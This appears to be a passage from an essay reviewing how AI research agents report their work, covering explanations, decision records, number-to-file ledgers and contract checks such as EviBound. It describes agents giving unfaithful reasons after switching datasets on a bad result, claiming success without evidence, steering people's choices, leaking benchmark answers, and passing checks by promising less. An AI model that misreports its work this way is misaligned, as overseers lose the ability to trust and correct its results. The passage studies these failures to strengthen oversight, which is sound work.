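Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, and they acknowledge that other differences could account for the 12% figure. For example, a system that cites clues well may also be right more often. An annotator who watched recordings of the matches noted an explanation as the reason for only 4.4% of revised answers, compared with 54.8% for agreement between AI systems. Explanations may still have influenced teams that never mentioned them.

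Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted correct answers and which predicted people's choices. The coherence of the reasoning, as rated by a language model, predicted whether the AI was right with 72% accuracy. People's choices depended more on surface features, and the presence of quotations predicted those choices with 70% accuracy. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the top predictors of both.

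So evidence helps, but people may respond to how it looks. An agent can add a quotation to almost any page. In the invented run, it could have cited a real file showing, correctly, that the product reviews have clean labels, and the researcher would still not know about the film reviews.

Evidence may not always need an accompanying explanation. Participants in the fact-checking study opened more of the documents when they had no explanation, and their decisions were not measurably worse. For a short result with a file behind it, a lab could reasonably show the file and leave out the explanation, though this is harder when the file has 50,000 rows.

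### A case for each option and no recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes evaluative AI, in which a system gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending an answer, and the person decides. The researcher's page would then have an entry for the film reviews as well as the product reviews. Fok and Weld's conjecture that people need to see the paths to all three exits of the maze rests on the same idea.

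In *Towards the New XAI*, Le and colleagues (2024) showed people evidence for and against each hypothesis. These people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation, but they also rejected slightly more good advice. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the two most likely answers did not significantly improve accuracy. The approach presumably depends on readers being able to weigh the evidence.

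This format would suit judgment calls like those in Anthropic's farming trial. An agent that made no recommendation couldn't have steered people toward one side as openly, but it would still have chosen which options to list, and it could have written a weak case for one of them.

The obvious drawback is that somebody has to make the decision. An agent that reaches a choice while the researcher is asleep must either wait or pick an option and continue, and once it has built half an analysis on that option, the other is at a disadvantage.

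An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by running every combination of defensible choices and reporting how much the result varies, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. The four analytical decisions in the farming trial had 16 combinations, which an agent could probably run with little compute. The board would then have seen how far the estimated gain depended on choices that no one had strong reasons to make either way. This is much less practical when each combination needs a night of training.

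### Records kept during the work

Journals ask researchers to disclose that they used AI, but not which choices it shaped. Trattner objects to this because AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, and argues that a short record kept during the work would let others check those choices. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* reports on a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which approaches it had suggested, or which of these the researchers accepted, rejected or revised.

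An honest disclosure can still be useless for this purpose. *Disclosure is not documentation* notes that a statement may satisfy a journal's policy by naming the tool and its general purpose without describing the workflow. For example, "We used an AI agent to run the experiments" would be true of the invented run but would not describe how the agent ran them.

The entry below shows what a record of one choice in that run might contain. Its layout and times are invented.

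| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 21:40, before any training on the product reviews |
| Choice | Which dataset to use for the main comparison |
| Options | Film reviews; product reviews |
| Results already seen | Film reviews: new method 0.4 points worse in a quick trial. Product reviews: none |
| Suggested by | Agent |
| Reason given | The product reviews have clean labels |
| Option chosen | Product reviews |
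| Researcher's response | None yet |

The reason given here is the same unfaithful sentence that appeared on the researcher's page, and recording it earlier did not make it true. The useful part is the row of results already seen, which shows that the new method had just done badly on the film reviews. Software can copy that row from the log, so it doesn't have to depend on the agent's account. A researcher who reads the row alongside the stated reason can ask, before the agent spends the night on product reviews, whether the poor result led it to choose them.

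An agent that writes its reason the next morning can tailor that reason to the 1.2-point gain. At 21:40 it doesn't have that result yet, so if it justifies its choice with a prediction about the product reviews and the prediction fails, the failure will stay on record.

DADR (Data Analysis Decision Records) is a file format for recording the choices behind an analysis. People accept or reject each proposed decision, and can then automatically check whether the code conforms to it. They can draft decisions from scratch or ask a language model to extract them from existing code. Extraction is convenient, but it produces a record after the fact. For example, the finished code in the invented run might load only the product reviews, leaving a model no evidence that the agent had tried anything else.

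Even a record kept at the time covers only the choices that someone recognizes as choices. The agent may never have considered tuning the ordinary classifier, so it would have recorded nothing about it. A fixed form could reveal this by requiring the agent to enter how many settings it tried for each method. If it entered twelve for another method and one for the ordinary classifier, a reader could easily see the difference in a few seconds.

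Older automated systems recorded some of the information needed to check their reasoning by default. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, was one of a line of systems that logged their hypotheses and the origins of their data in machine-readable form. The paper also examined 24 older and newer research systems. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Without the traces, outsiders can learn from the code what a system is able to do but can't see what it did in a particular run.

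*Symposium* (2026) goes further by giving a small research community one shared record of its agents' work, stored separately from the agents. People and other agents can then review earlier findings before building on them. The separation matters because a replacement agent can't explain what its predecessor was thinking.

I expect such records to help researchers, but the evidence here is about what is missing from papers and releases. None of it comes from a trial where people judged research with and without a decision record. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run by planting a switch like the one at 21:40 and counting how many readers question it.

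### Linking each number to a file

The largest attempt to tie claims to evidence is a twelve-week experiment by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, described in detail in Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

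That is an impressive result for the record, given how often the numbers in earlier agents' papers did not match their files. But a number can match its file and still come from a flawed experiment. In one case, an agent audited its own submission after a warning from the editor of a journal that the agents had founded, found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. A ledger could still have traced the 91.7% to its file, because the experiment had produced that number.

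Someone had to look at how the experiment worked to find the leak. The journal's AI referees, which read only the text, objected to a known flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected ones. If half of all drafts were broken, an objection would raise the chance that a draft was broken from 50% to only about 52%. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". This is discouraging for a format that relies on candor, since disclosure earned the corrected drafts little credit.

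Running code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the saved data. In these tests, 77 of the 156 criticisms classed as major undermined a paper's main finding, as did 24 of the 120 classed as minor. The written criticisms were therefore reasonably useful for deciding what to test, but they were a poor substitute for running the tests.

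The ledger also did not help with interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. At one point, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Such a plot would be misleading even if every point linked to a genuine output file.

AI judges rated the agents' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than matched human preprints for how well their claims fitted their evidence. I would not put much weight on this, because the judges read only text, and all 21 text-only judge configurations that the same project tested on scrambled text failed the test. The ratings also don't measure whether a person reading the papers would form a correct view of them.

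### Making the agent prove that it finished

A ledger lets people check a claim after an agent has made it. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes software that blocks unsupported claims before they reach the report. It has two checks:

- Before the run, the agent must submit a contract that names the files and measurements it will produce. Three other agents review it, and the software rejects placeholders such as "TBD".
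- After the run, the software looks up the run in a separate tracking system. It confirms that the run finished and that the promised files exist. If the contract requires particular measurements, it also confirms that their values fall within the agreed range.

Chen compared this with a system that told an agent to reflect on and criticize its own work but had no checks. That agent claimed success on all eight test tasks but gave no evidence that software could verify. With both checks, seven tasks passed, and the first check blocked the eighth because its contract contained a placeholder. Total running time rose from 24 to 26 minutes.

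The comparison exaggerates the benefit. Logging was optional in the system without checks, so the agent may have completed some tasks properly without saving the evidence. Chen also tested a third system that had only the second check, and counted two of its eight claims as false. But the check rejected both, so a reader would never have seen them.

Each system attempted each task once, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a file either exists or doesn't. One attempt does show whether an agent saved a particular file, but not how often an agent will fail to save one.

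In the most revealing case, the agent promised eight measurements but had written code for only five. The first check caught this, and the agent got its contract approved by reducing the promise to five. This was a sensible repair, but it also shows how an agent can pass the software's checks by promising less. In the invented run, a contract that mentioned only accuracy would have passed both checks with the balanced score still missing from the page.

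So it matters who writes the contract. If the researcher had required the balanced score, the results on every dataset tried and the number of settings for each classifier, the agent could not have finished without producing them. Writing those three lines would have taken her less time than reading the page. She would have needed to know in advance what could go wrong, but a lab could reuse the same lines for most comparisons between methods.

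Stricter systems have the same limit. Chen (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, specifies six conditions that a claim must meet before publication, including conditions on its evidence, the runs behind it and who authorized it. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another. Tests on models of the protocol explored over 110,000 safe states and caught all 76 deliberately unsafe setups. Chen states that these results do not establish that the published claims are true or that the protocol works in the field.

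Much also depends on how these results are shown to a human reader. She won't look through 2,050 links between numbers and files, so she would probably see a mark beside each number that passed. In the trial of the redesigned trace, people who missed an error were more confident when they saw green checks, and people caught no more errors with the checks than without them. A reader could become overconfident in the same way if she takes "matches file" to mean "correct". It might be safer to leave the verified numbers unmarked and show her only the ones that failed, along with anything her contract asked for that the agent did not deliver.
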